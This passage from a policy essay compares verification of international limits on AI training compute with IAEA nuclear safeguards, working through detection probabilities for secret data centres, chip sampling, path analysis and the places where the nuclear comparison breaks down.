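The third path comes from *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which says large groups of chips would very likely be known and monitored, while small secret ones might not be. It suggests reviewing training at the monitored sites for new methods that could have come from forbidden research.

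For the secret data centre, suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of noticing the missing chips through sampling, a 30% chance of finding the site and a 30% chance of learning about the project from staff. If the three measures fail independently, the combined detection probability is about 95%. Without independence, it is still at least 90%, because sampling alone provides that. But if the chips were never registered, sampling the register cannot reveal that they are missing. The combined probability then falls to 51% with independence, and could be as low as 30% without it. Shavit notes that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips that governments may be unable to locate.

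A check of 230 chips once a year might come too late, because 1,000 missing chips would take about 290 days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP at the speed and utilisation in the earlier example. A State that wanted 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time would need 10,000 chips, and inspectors could detect their absence with 90% probability by checking 24.

Scher and Thiergart also warn that exempting every small data centre could open another way to evade verification, because several groups of around 5,000 chips might together carry out a large training run. One of their preferred responses is to divide chips into groups of perhaps 128 and limit the data that can pass between groups. The chips could still answer users' text questions, but the connections between groups would be too slow to train a model together efficiently. Inspectors could check the networking equipment without reading any code.

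Baker and colleagues divide verification into tasks, including checking that declarations are accurate, that declared work follows the rules, and that no chips or work are missing from the declarations. They take the detection probability of the whole system to be roughly that of the weakest task, because the State can choose how to cheat. If the probabilities for four tasks are 95%, 90%, 80% and 30%, the State can choose the route with a 30% risk of detection. An independent measure with a 50% chance of detecting the violation would raise the overall figure to 65% if it covered the weakest task, but would add nothing if it covered only the strongest.

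They note that this rule ignores violations divided among several tasks, for which the detection probability depends on correlation. They propose setting a stricter limit for each task. With an overall limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and two tasks, inspectors would look for 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in each, because any division must put at least that much in one of them. The smaller amount is harder to detect. In the compute balance with a 5% error, the detection probability is 20% for 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with 48% for 10²⁶.

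Path analysis had been applied beyond civil nuclear material before anyone proposed these systems for AI. In November 2014, specialists at a European research centre in Ispra, Italy, used it on a fictional treaty between two nuclear-armed States. Allen, Dreicer and colleagues (2015) report in *Systems Approach to Arms Control Verification* that the treaty capped each State's total warheads and allowed it to deploy no more than 500. In one cheating path, a State increased its deployed force to 660 by loading declared reserve warheads onto declared reserve aircraft, both of which it could legally hold separately.

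The exercise helped participants identify where monitoring would be most useful, such as at the aircraft and missiles, but it did not produce a detection probability for the treaty. Participants had not agreed on how many warheads would count as a significant quantity, and one extra warhead might be harmless or a sign of large-scale cheating. Nobody had agreed on the verification measures either, so Allen and colleagues concluded that cumulative detection probabilities could not be determined in advance. They also warned that permitted activities could hide forbidden ones.

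The same limits would apply to verifying AI compute. A data centre that trains permitted models already has the chips, power and staff for a forbidden training run, just as a nuclear-armed State already has warheads and aircraft. Path analysis could show that a proposed system has no measure against secret data centres, but for now any detection probability for a whole path would be an expert's guess.

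### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The IAEA's significant quantity is based on physics that does not change from year to year, though the quantity may be too large, as critics argue. A compute limit has no such fixed basis, because better algorithms can reduce the compute needed to train an equally capable model. If developers need only a tenth as much, inspectors have to look for 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶. In the earlier examples, this lowers the detection probability of the compute balance from 48% to 7% and raises the number of work segments to repeat from 28 to 290. Shavit's plan would also need about ten times as many checks.

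Shavit replies that the most worrying runs may be those near the current frontier, which will probably remain large and therefore easy to detect. Baker and colleagues agree that verification could not permanently prevent a given capability from spreading, and see its role as overseeing the newest systems while governments prepare defences against them. This is reasonable, but it gives AI verification a more limited purpose than nuclear safeguards, under which the ban on diverting 8 kg of plutonium never expires.

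Models are also easy to copy. A State that diverts plutonium has a single stock of it, which inspectors may later find and place under safeguards. Once a forbidden model exists, its owner can copy the weights undetectably, as Shavit acknowledges, and use them on ordinary chips. Detecting the training run 30 days after it ends may then be too late to prevent harm, although it could still deter a State that fears the consequences. To catch a run before it finishes, Shavit suggests setting the detection threshold at a fraction of the real limit, but a threshold of one-tenth would require about ten times as many checks.

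The evidence also differs. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that safeguards work because inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, while AI capabilities have no physical equivalent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares chip registers to material accountancy and power monitoring to environmental sampling, but notes that chips are not radioactive. Particles in North Korea revealed the age of plutonium years after its separation, whereas power use that nobody recorded at the time leaves no comparable trace.

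Limits on compute avoid part of this objection, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity. But compute is only a rough indicator of how dangerous a model is. Baker and colleagues accept that even a perfectly verified limit could fail to achieve its purpose if governments chose the wrong rule.

The IAEA bases its performance values on years of paired readings by operators and inspectors. Another obstacle is that compute has no comparable record, so the errors of 1%, 5% and 10% in the table above are only illustrations. Existing data on how efficiently developers train models could help with a first estimate. Baker and colleagues also call for pilot programmes and tests by teams who try to defeat the system.

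Such tests could provide the first real detection probabilities, but with wide margins of error. If inspectors found 18 of 20 hidden runs, the estimate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99%. The estimate would also apply only to the methods of hiding runs that the test team had tried, and a State might find another.

Software adds a kind of shared failure that is rare among nuclear instruments. The camera fault of 2000 affected units in places with high neutron levels, but a flaw in chip firmware could affect every chip of the same type, regardless of location. A State could keep such a flaw secret for later use. Engineers can correct some firmware after manufacture, but usually not the hardware. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100 chips would cost about $120 billion.

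Baker and colleagues also describe separate monitoring devices, which inspectors could buy from trusted suppliers and fit to existing chips. Random inspections of these devices could reveal physical tampering, and devices from different suppliers would be less likely to share a hidden flaw. They admit that the devices give a less precise picture of a chip's work than features inside the chip, and that inspectors might need millions of them. Using one sensor for a whole rack of servers would be cheaper but would increase the error in the balance.

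Scher and Thiergart argue instead that more access for inspectors can substitute for technology that is not yet mature. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and, if a State allows it, read the code that the chips run. Data centre operators may resist such access much more strongly than nuclear plant operators resist measurements, because the code and weights are among their most valuable secrets.

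*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that if nobody trusts the monitoring, States might have to either give full visibility into all the work on their chips or switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival States confirm that they are off. Switching them off would remove the need to estimate utilisation, because a chip without power performs no operations. But it would also end the economic benefits of using the chips, and inspectors would still need to know where all of them were.
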